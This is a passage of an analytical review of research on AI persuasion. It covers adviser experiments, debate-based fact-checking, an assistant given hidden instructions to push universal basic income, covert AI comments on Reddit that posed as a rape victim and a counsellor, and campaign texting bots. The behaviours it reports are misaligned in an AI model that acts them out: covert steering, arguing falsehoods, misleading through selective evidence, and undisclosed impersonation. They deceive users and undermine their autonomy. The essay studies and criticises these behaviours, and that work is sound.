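People who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser. The others trusted it 10 points more than the good one, though that difference could be chance. The first two experiments had similar results on questions that people were unsure about. Among people who saw the correct answers, 95 percent followed an adviser that had been right, and 61 percent followed one that had been wrong four times. Among those who didn't see the answers, 90 percent followed the adviser that had been right and 89 percent followed the one that had been wrong.

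This helps explain why quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' contest became warier of Claude after it had argued for wrong answers. They had stayed confident in the right answer, so they could tell from their own knowledge, without the feedback, that Claude was wrong.

Whether there is a truth advantage also seems to depend on knowledge. Jones and colleagues combined results from all four experiments to estimate how often an AI adviser would change the answers of people with different levels of initial confidence.

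| Initial confidence | Persuaded to give up a wrong answer | Persuaded to give up a right answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

People who are confident and right probably know something they can check the adviser's argument against. People who are unsure have less to check it against, so a false argument persuades them about as well as a true one. That may be why GPT-4o showed no truth advantage on average with conspiracy theories, since Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure.

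The adviser's arguments matter too. When the adviser stated an answer without defending it, true answers did no better than false ones among people who got no feedback. In conversation, true answers did much better in the first four rounds. Some falsehoods are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. GPT-4.5 sometimes had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, and it gave up in 54 percent of those conversations. False claims about policy are rarely as easy to disprove as this arithmetic error.

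In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 competed with human advisers, who were other participants. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 percent of conversations and with the human advisers in 65 percent. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with a true answer and 63 percent with a false one. The gap between true and false answers looks smaller for GPT-5, but this difference could be due to chance.

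In the first experiment, participants who saw the correct answers knew that the worst adviser was often wrong, but they didn't know why. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to argue for wrong answers.

### A debate that checks the news

One way to help people spot errors is to have machines argue about a claim in front of them. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference on artificial intelligence, presents ED2D, a system that debates whether a news claim is true. Four copies of GPT-4o argue that the claim is true and four argue that it is false. During the debate, the system picks out up to five names or ideas from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Both teams use these passages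 in their arguments. Other copies of GPT-4o then score each side on five criteria, including factuality and the reliability of sources, and the higher total decides the verdict.

Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged in the first half of 2025. ED2D's verdicts matched Snopes's on 77.9 percent of them, compared with 74.1 percent for an earlier version without retrieval and 60.0 percent for GPT-4o alone.

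They then asked 200 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ED2D's verdict and debate, Snopes's explanation, or both. One group of 100 got claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the other got claims it had misclassified. The table shows how often people were right.

| What people saw | False claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D wrong |
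|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D helped people nearly as much as Snopes did when it was right, but people did worse with it than with no help when it was wrong. Showing them an accurate Snopes explanation as well only partly offset the effect of ED2D's error. On false claims, people answered correctly 68.0 percent of the time when they saw both explanations, compared with 81.2 percent when they saw only the one from Snopes.

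ED2D correctly judged 81 percent of the false claims and 74 percent of the true ones, so its errors were less common relative to its successes than the table makes them look. At those rates, it would raise people's accuracy from about 63 to 73 percent on false claims and from 68 to 74 percent on true ones. Adding ED2D to Snopes would barely change accuracy, because its errors would cancel out the extra help. Accuracy would go from about 85 to 84 percent on false claims and from 87 to 88 percent on true ones. A system like this is therefore most useful where no human fact-check exists. These estimates are rough because each condition had only 25 people.

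ED2D's debates may also have a lasting benefit. When people afterwards judged ten new claims without help, those who had seen ED2D's correct debates were right 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.9 percent for those who had seen only claims. Evidence from other AI fact-checkers is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which fact-checks from ChatGPT didn't necessarily help people judge headlines or share accurate news.

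### Three ways retrieved evidence can mislead

Retrieval can fail because the source is false, the model misreads it, or the model selects only evidence that favours one side. In an invented example, a machine argues that a city should make its buses free. Ten other cities have done so, but car traffic fell in only two, Alder and Birch.

| Failure | What the machine tells people | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
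|---|---|---|---|
| False source | Traffic fell in all ten cities, according to a blog that got this wrong | Yes | No |
| Misread source | Traffic fell in most of the cities, according to a study that found a fall in two | No | No |
| One-sided selection | Traffic fell in Alder and Birch, according to the same study | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who opens a cited study can catch a machine's misreading of it, but if the machine correctly quotes a blog that is wrong, a checker has to consult other sources. ED2D could make the first kind of error by labeling a passage as supporting a claim that it refutes, and the second by relying on an error in Wikipedia.

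Neither test detects one-sided selection. A fact-checking model that rates one claim at a time would score the claim about Alder and Birch as fully accurate, even though the claim leaves people with the wrong idea about free buses. The accuracy figures in the persuasion studies therefore don't measure this problem, and an AI could score 100 percent while still misleading people.

The conspiracy experiments suggest that this risk is real. Costello and colleagues examined the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims on average. When standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory in these conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in its conversations overall. With the accuracy instruction, the rise was 5.1 points. Some claims in these conversations were still false, but the model could also mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their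 context.

Selection is also harder to recognise than a false statement. Researchers who labelled transcripts for Jones and colleagues agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category, with a kappa of 0.36. Only 1.4 percent of conversations in those experiments contained misleading statements but no false ones, probably because the instructions let the persuaders lie. A model that had to be accurate would have more reason to rely on selection.

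ED2D has a partial defence, because its opposing team can bring up the eight cities where traffic didn't fall. This works only if the search finds them and the judges give them proper weight. One ED2D debate was about the claim that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air. The judges sided with the team defending the claim, partly because it made good use of the precautionary principle. That principle is a reason to close the lid in case the claim is true, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

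## Evidence from field experiments and systems in public use

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it. In a study published in November 2026, Velez and colleagues instead gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose AI assistant. For some of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, but only when a conversation came near the subject. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

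### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They then used the new assistant for four weeks before any persuasion began, and their average trust in it rose slightly.

Velez and colleagues picked universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and automation. AI companies might also have an interest in promoting it. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied guaranteed income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

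Software randomly assigned 1,422 people to an assistant with hidden instructions to raise universal basic income (UBI) at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. It assigned 1,106 to an ordinary version. Another 632 used the ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat about UBI during the final survey. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

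| | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When people gave their views | Up to eight weeks after an argument | Straight after the conversation |

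One reason for the small effect is that universal basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and a list of suggested money topics, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

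The two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, did persuade people in a separate test. A single assigned conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Velez and colleagues think a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of the hidden instructions was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. These people had also chosen to talk about different things from the rest, which could explain some of the difference. But most of the effect in the 2026 contest had faded by the ten-month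 follow-up, so the tenfold gap here may partly exist because the hidden arguments had more time to fade. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

On a five-point scale, participants with the persuasive assistant agreed slightly more than the others that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a large effect would have to argue openly, which is easier to detect and more likely to drive users away. The evidence that it would drive users away is weak, however, because participants with the persuasive assistant trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs and sent about as many messages.

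The result applies to one fairly cautious method, a short instruction added to an existing model. A company could instead train a model to favour a position or have it search sources that do. It could also slant answers on many issues at once, or do so for years. Participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which could have put them on guard. On the other hand, universal basic income was supposed to be an easy subject for persuasion, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides.

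### AI accounts on Change My View

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on the Reddit debating forum Change My View without telling its users. Their preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The first used only the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had changed someone's view. For every post, the system wrote 16 drafts, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning comment before it was posted, usually about 15 minutes after the system started.

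A poster who reconsiders their view can award the commenter a "delta". The table shows how often the comments earned one.

| Kind of comment | Earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on past successes | 9% | 5–14% |
| Other users' direct replies | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing personal details made almost no difference, as in the larger experiments on political persuasion. The gap between AI and people is harder to interpret, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human commenters. The human figure also includes careless one-line replies, while every AI comment had been chosen over 15 other candidates. A comparison with users who had already earned at least 30 deltas partly addresses this, and the personalised version did better than 98 percent of them.

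The researchers also dropped more than half of the posts because the people who wrote them later deleted them, leaving 478. People who had changed their minds may have been less likely to delete a post, which would inflate the AI's success rate. But even if the AI had persuaded none of the people who deleted their posts, it would still have earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, assuming the three groups were equal in size. That is 6.6 percent, more than twice the human rate.

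It is less clear why the accounts earned deltas. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Invented experiences like these may persuade someone who would have rejected the same argument without them. A delta also marks only that someone reconsidered a view, not how far the view moved or whether the change lasted.

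The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers apologised for breaking them. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

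Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to one another, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers then abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

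The researchers' argument about invited criticism is their best, but it applies to only part of what they did. Someone who asks strangers to challenge an opinion hasn't agreed to hear from a fictional rape victim. The researchers could also have told the moderators about the study while keeping it secret from users. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, though they might well have refused this study. Velez and colleagues warned their participants that they might see persuasive information, which meant accepting that some would be suspicious.

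### Campaigns that text back

Some American campaigns now use AI to argue with voters by text message, outside any research study. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. It worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up about 50 by July 2026.

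Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, Convos and a group called Defend Our Courts built a chatbot that supported candidate Chris Taylor. It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about her record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided received texts and that over 10,000 replied. That is a reply rate of about 0.9 percent.

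Another vendor, Vector Political, gave NPR figures that look much better: 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. But it also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages, which is about 1 percent. Both could be right if each person received several messages or if many of the replies were requests to stop. The 1 percent figure seems safer for estimating persuasion.

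The campaigns also use these conversations to find out what voters want. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, Ace Parsi, who is "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots as another way to make people feel heard. Nathan Rifkin, whose company does outreach for progressive groups, told NPR that he thinks the risks are too great because a voter could lead the bot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

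The vendors' counts don't measure whether these conversations changed any votes. People who reply to a candidate's text may already like the candidate, or may want an argument. To measure persuasion, a campaign would need a control group of voters who got no texts. Ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, which gives little reason to expect a large effect on turnout from these conversations.

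### Answers in threads and search results

Users of the social network X can bring Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into an argument by tagging it in a reply. The practice is common enough in politics that Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study of it during Portugal's 2025 elections, whose title begins "Grok, is this true?" The person who tags Grok may want a fact-check or just support for their side. Everyone reading the thread can see the answer, including people who would never have asked a chatbot about politics.

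Public answers also make mistakes easier to catch. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot could be much less blatant, for instance by favouring some sources over others.

A covert influence operation uses fake accounts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Much of what outsiders know about AI in these operations comes from developers' reports on misuse of their models, such as *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite. A developer can see what an operator asked its model to write, but it generally can't see who read the result or whether they believed it. It also can't see operators who run a freely available model on their own computers. The Zurich experiment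 is probably the closest thing to a measured influence operation. Its accounts posted for four months, and the researchers say no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

Search engines now place AI summaries of the pages they find near the top of the results, so people see them without asking for an argument. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether such summaries changed attitudes on four disputed health issues, using mock search pages and 2,004 participants. Some pages had a summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the control pages had none.

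Summaries stressing benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries stressing harms made them less favourable by 0.27. The summaries about harms also lowered both support for policies and what people intended to do by more than 0.2 standard deviations, while the changes in these measures from the summaries about benefits could easily be due to chance. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on the other two measures.

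An effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation is large for a paragraph that isn't part of a conversation. But people gave their views immediately after reading, and each summary took one side. A real summary that listed both benefits and harms might change people's views much less, or in no consistent direction. Even so, a search company doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject, as Velez and colleagues' assistant did, because the user has already typed it in.

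### The arithmetic of reach

These uses differ more in how many people they reach than in how well they argue. A rough estimate of influence multiplies four numbers:

people reached × share who engage × effect on those people × share of the effect that lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Two experiments with 10,417 people covered acceptance. A chatbot using Claude was about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the videos each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees for state residents by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 of those points remained after five weeks.

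For the first step, the researchers bought a $199.74 advertisement on Meta's platforms to recruit people for a chat, and 55 people said at least one thing to the chatbot. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, each supporter costs about $74.

| Method | Cost per person | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per supporter |
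|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for a chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, no chat | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Whether the chatbot is cheaper than the YouTube advertisement depends almost entirely on a guess about how well each would work in the real world. The chatbot looks cheaper under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, which heavily favour it. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well as it did in the experiment, while the advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its effect, the estimate of the most pessimistic of the 12 experts they surveyed. At the median expert's estimate of 14 percent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per supporter, a fraction of what any of the chatbots cost.

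Newer models may be more persuasive once people are talking to them. Three of the same researchers report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) that seven recent models out-persuaded standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments. But because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling a model's effect helps a campaign no more than raising the reply rate from 1 percent to 2 percent.

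The next table applies the formula to a million people. The first three rows use the 13-point effect and assume that 38 percent (5 / 13) of it lasts. The third row also assumes that 15 percent of the people who reply to a text go on to exchange ten or more messages, and that nobody else changes their mind.

| Method | Share who engage | Effect (points) | Share that lasts | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
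| Advertisement paying $1 for a chat | 0.9% | 13 | 38% | about 440 |
| Campaign texts, every reply counts | 1% | 13 | 38% | about 500 |
| Campaign texts, only long exchanges count | 0.15% | 13 | 38% | about 75 |
| Assistant with hidden instructions | 60% | 1.7 | 100% | about 10,000 |

The last row uses the eight-week experiment. Its 1-point effect on the yes-or-no question becomes 1.7 points if the effect came entirely from the 60 percent who encountered UBI. Despite its small effect on each person, this method gains 20 times as many supporters per million people as the campaign texts, because people already use the system and don't have to be persuaded to start a conversation.

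That row is also the least reliable. The plausible range for the 1-point effect includes zero, and its upper end would give 37,000 supporters. The estimate counts the full effect at the end of the eight weeks, although it would presumably fade afterwards. Velez and colleagues also paid people to keep chatting and steered them towards economic topics. They estimate that without the extra topics, it would have taken another 11 weeks for as many people to encounter UBI. Still, the calculation shows that a small effect per person isn't a good enough reason to dismiss persuasion by a company with many millions of users. A campaign that has to recruit each person separately is much more limited by how many people it can reach.

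### Little influence, or little evidence of it

One reading of this evidence is that the large effects in persuasion experiments mostly don't carry over to ordinary life. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and figures on what people discuss with chatbots support him. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Per million conversations, about 5,100 concerned elections or voting, and about 100 included a request for advice on how to vote. The people who raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

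Alternatively, influence may be happening where nobody can measure it. Conversations with chatbots are private, and campaigns that use AI texting often don't want to be named. In the eight-week experiment, the signs that users had noticed the bias were differences of about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers could detect them by comparing about 2,000 people in two randomly assigned groups, which an ordinary user can't do.

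Persuasion may also be hard to spot because chatbots argue all the time. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and used another model to label the persuasive techniques in them. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63 percent of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique was "logical appeal", a label that would cover most explanations. The audit shows that chatbot advice usually comes with reasons, but because the users were also simulated, it doesn't show that those reasons changed anyone's view.

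The first reading has better evidence, at least for brief political asides from an assistant. Velez and colleagues had the complete logs and a control group, so they should have detected a large effect. The second reading explains why evidence might be missing, but that doesn't show that the influence exists. The second reading is most plausible for people who bring up politics themselves and want a long answer, and the experiment included few of them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has chosen the subject and has a reason to keep reading, which is very close to the situation in the survey experiments.

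## Effects on public deliberation

An AI advocate that argues well and costs almost nothing could damage public debate or improve it. Hackenburg and colleagues give reasons to expect either at the end of their account of the 2026 contest, and conclude that the outcome depends on what AI persuasion displaces.

### Compared with what?

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, by Tappin, who also co-authored the contest, makes this argument at length by comparing chatbots to new drugs. The same drug can look effective against a placebo and useless against the standard treatment. To learn how a chatbot affects society, researchers have to compare it with the counterfactual, meaning whatever people would have done or seen without it.

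In the 2026 contest, AI's effect was about 13 points compared with no persuasion, but only 4.6 points compared with an elite debater. The 13-point figure is relevant if a campaign uses AI to reach people it would otherwise not have contacted, while 4.6 is closer if AI replaces skilled volunteers who were already texting those people.

Tappin also compares the honesty of chatbots with that of political advertisements. Persuasive chatbots make false claims and present evidence selectively, but political advertisements are also "awash with spin, cherry picking" and similar techniques. A chatbot that mentions only the favourable studies of preschool may be no worse than the leaflet it replaces. He adds that we should still want chatbots to do better than the average advertisement.

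A chatbot may do more harm than a television advertisement even if both are equally selective with evidence, because other people can't see what it tells each voter. Opponents and journalists can watch an advertisement and rebut its two or three claims. A chatbot can make dozens of claims in private, and different ones to each voter, so opponents don't know which claims to answer. Pointing out that advertisements are selective too is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal public debate, but it leaves out this difference.

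Search engines aren't neutral either, so a voter who switches to a chatbot exchanges one set of choices about what to show for another. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (2026) reports on queries that named no party and revealed no preference. The share of results that directly mentioned parties, politicians or political groups ranged from 7 percent for Bing, for the European elections, to 59 percent for Google, in the United States.

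In practice, nobody knows what AI advocacy is replacing. Tappin points out that browsing records miss what people do offline, that people remember their own habits badly, and that the alternatives change as AI spreads. For example, a friend someone would otherwise have called may also be talking to a chatbot.

### Who gets the advocate

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and governments could buy the best systems to replace the professional persuaders they now hire. If everyone can buy the best systems, power could instead go to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

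The opposing argument is that small charities and local activists can't afford professional canvassers, so a cheap debating system should help them more than it helps rivals that already have staff.

This reply leaves out the cost of finding listeners, which a small group still has to pay even though AI makes the argument nearly free. For chats with people recruited through a Meta advertisement, recruitment made up nearly all of the $3.68 cost.

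Suppose a residents' group has $1,000, its opponent has $100,000, and a conversation costs $4. The group can pay for 250 conversations and the opponent for 25,000. In a national campaign, the opponent keeps its 100-to-1 advantage. But if the dispute is about a bypass and only 5,000 people live nearby, the opponent can reach all of them for $20,000, and its advantage falls to 20 to 1. Cheap advocacy should therefore help small groups most in local disputes, where a richer opponent soon runs out of new people to reach.

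Nobody seems to have tested either prediction in a real campaign. But the richest buyers may gain less than feared from having the best system, since a model's size made only a modest difference to its persuasiveness and extra training made a small, freely available model much more persuasive.

Freely available models also limit what suppliers can do, since a group that one company turns away can run its own. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, for example, but one company's refusals have little effect on a determined campaign. They matter more for the millions of people who use the assistant they already have and never learn which arguments it won't make.

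*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that when users raised political subjects, 89.5 percent of their requests were for information, writing or document processing, so most were not looking for an advocate. Much of this was practical work with public institutions. If AI does spread power more widely, it may do so largely by helping people deal with a benefits office or object to a planning application, which the persuasion experiments don't measure.

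### Learning more, or drowning in claims

Because AI persuades with large amounts of information, it might leave people better informed even when it is used to change their minds. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots inform people as well as a search engine does.

In a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election, about a third of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks.

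They then recruited 1,147 other people for an experiment on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements from 1 to 7, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. Software randomly assigned them to use either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). The two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

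After doing research with a chatbot or through search, people believed true statements more and false ones less, with no clear difference between the two methods. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and searchers about 20. Both groups also moved towards progressive positions by similar amounts, so a change of opinion after using a chatbot is not necessarily caused by the chatbot.

The claim that people learned "as effectively" with chatbots is a little too strong. The best estimate of the difference was close to zero, but its plausible range ran from about a third less learning with chatbots to about half more. To show equivalence, the whole range would have to fall within the differences that Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to regard as negligible, and it extends beyond them on both sides. They treat the result as support for equivalence because the range covers all of those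 negligible differences. The experiment rules out a drastic loss of learning, but a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to flatter users by supporting what they already believed. On average, neither instruction changed what people learned. This is reassuring but hard to interpret, because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. It may have pulled some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

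Other comparisons with search engines broadly agree. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that Americans who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than those who used Google. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 young, politically unaffiliated voters talked to a chatbot about their policy priorities. The voters learned a lot, but this didn't lead them to affiliate with a party.

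*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared GPT-4o with Google News and reported the most worrying result: GPT-4o's users thought they had learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation. Tappin also cites a review in which chatbots did worse than material written by scientific organisations in some experiments and as well or better in others. Most of this research used models from 2023 to 2025, often without web search, so current assistants may well do better.

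All of these people had set out to learn something. The objection about overload concerns people whom an AI is trying to persuade, who may end up "drowning in information", as Hackenburg and colleagues put it. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking the about 37 claims that the full-speed AI made in a conversation would take an hour and a quarter, while checking a human debater's three claims would take six minutes.

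People reported learning more from the full-speed AI than from the slowed one, but the comparison with Google News shows that feeling informed is weak evidence of learning. The contest didn't include a knowledge test. Researchers could test people's knowledge of both sides of the issue after they talk to a fast or slow version of the same AI. Scores should be higher with the fast version if the extra 25 claims informed people, but if the claims overwhelmed them, their opinions would change while their scores stayed the same.

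The benefits may also go mostly to people who need them least. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) reports that longer conversations with a model mainly helped reflective users who were already confident about politics. A large volume of claims might widen the gap between people who follow politics closely and everyone else, even if average knowledge rises.

### One adviser or two

A listener who can't check 37 claims might do better if a second machine argued against those claims. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on topics where people already had strong beliefs. They recruited 68 people. Half accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

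In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. All the copies had sources to cite.

Participants were right 70.1 percent of the time after hearing two advisers and 60.0 percent after hearing one, an advantage of about 10 points. The advantage was largest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 points. For sceptics, it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The published paper also covers climate claims. In the abstract, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects, so it was presumably smaller for climate.

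These averages combine single advisers that argued for the truth with those that argued against it. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the researchers' breakdown of the COVID-19 sessions, show the two groups separately.

| Participants right at the end | Two opposed advisers | One adviser, arguing for the truth | One adviser, arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 71% | 86% | 29% |
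| Sceptical beliefs | 69% | 82% | 47% |
| Everyone | 70% | 84% | 37% |

Before receiving any advice, people were right about 62 percent of the time. An honest adviser improved their accuracy more than a debate did, but a misleading adviser greatly reduced it, and debate offered some protection against that harm. On these figures, a single adviser would help people as much as a debate if it argued for the truth about 70 percent of the time, and would help them more if it did so more often.

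The table also shows why people with mainstream beliefs seemed to gain most. Debate itself improved each group by about 7 points, but the misleading adviser fooled the mainstream group far more often, so that group had more to gain from hearing it contradicted. The sceptics may have trusted the AI less, but this is only a guess, because each group had only 34 people, most of whom judged several claims.

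The result applies to public debate only if people hear both machines. In the experiment, the two advisers shared a conversation and answered each other. If two campaigns each send a chatbot to text voters, most of those who reply will talk to only one of them. The campaigns' effects may cancel out in the national vote, but each of these voters still has only one adviser, which may well be the misleading one.

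Policy questions are also harder than these claims, which scientific papers had already settled. Two advisers can both be accurate about preschool and still disagree about whether it is worth the money. A debate might help people by revealing what each side left out, but there is no correct answer to measure the improvement against. The experiment also didn't test unequal opponents. If one side has a better model or more evidence to cite, a debate could make its advantage look fair.

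### The Habermas Machine

AI can also assist public debate without taking a side. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant suggested rewordings to people arguing about a divisive political subject. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions did not change.

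In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had an AI write a statement that a whole group could accept. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. People in Britain, in groups of about five, each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those rankings in a simulated election.

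In an invented election about bus fares, the candidate statements are X (make all buses free), Y (make them free for children and pensioners) and Z (keep fares and buy more buses).

| Person | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | X, Y, Z |
| Cleo, Dev | Z, Y, X |
| Eva | Y, X, Z |

Y beats X by three votes to two, because Cleo, Dev and Eva prefer it. It also beats Z by three to two, with the votes of Ana, Ben and Eva. Y therefore wins, although only one person ranks it first. The real participants then criticised the leading statement, the system used their criticisms to write new versions, and the participants voted again.

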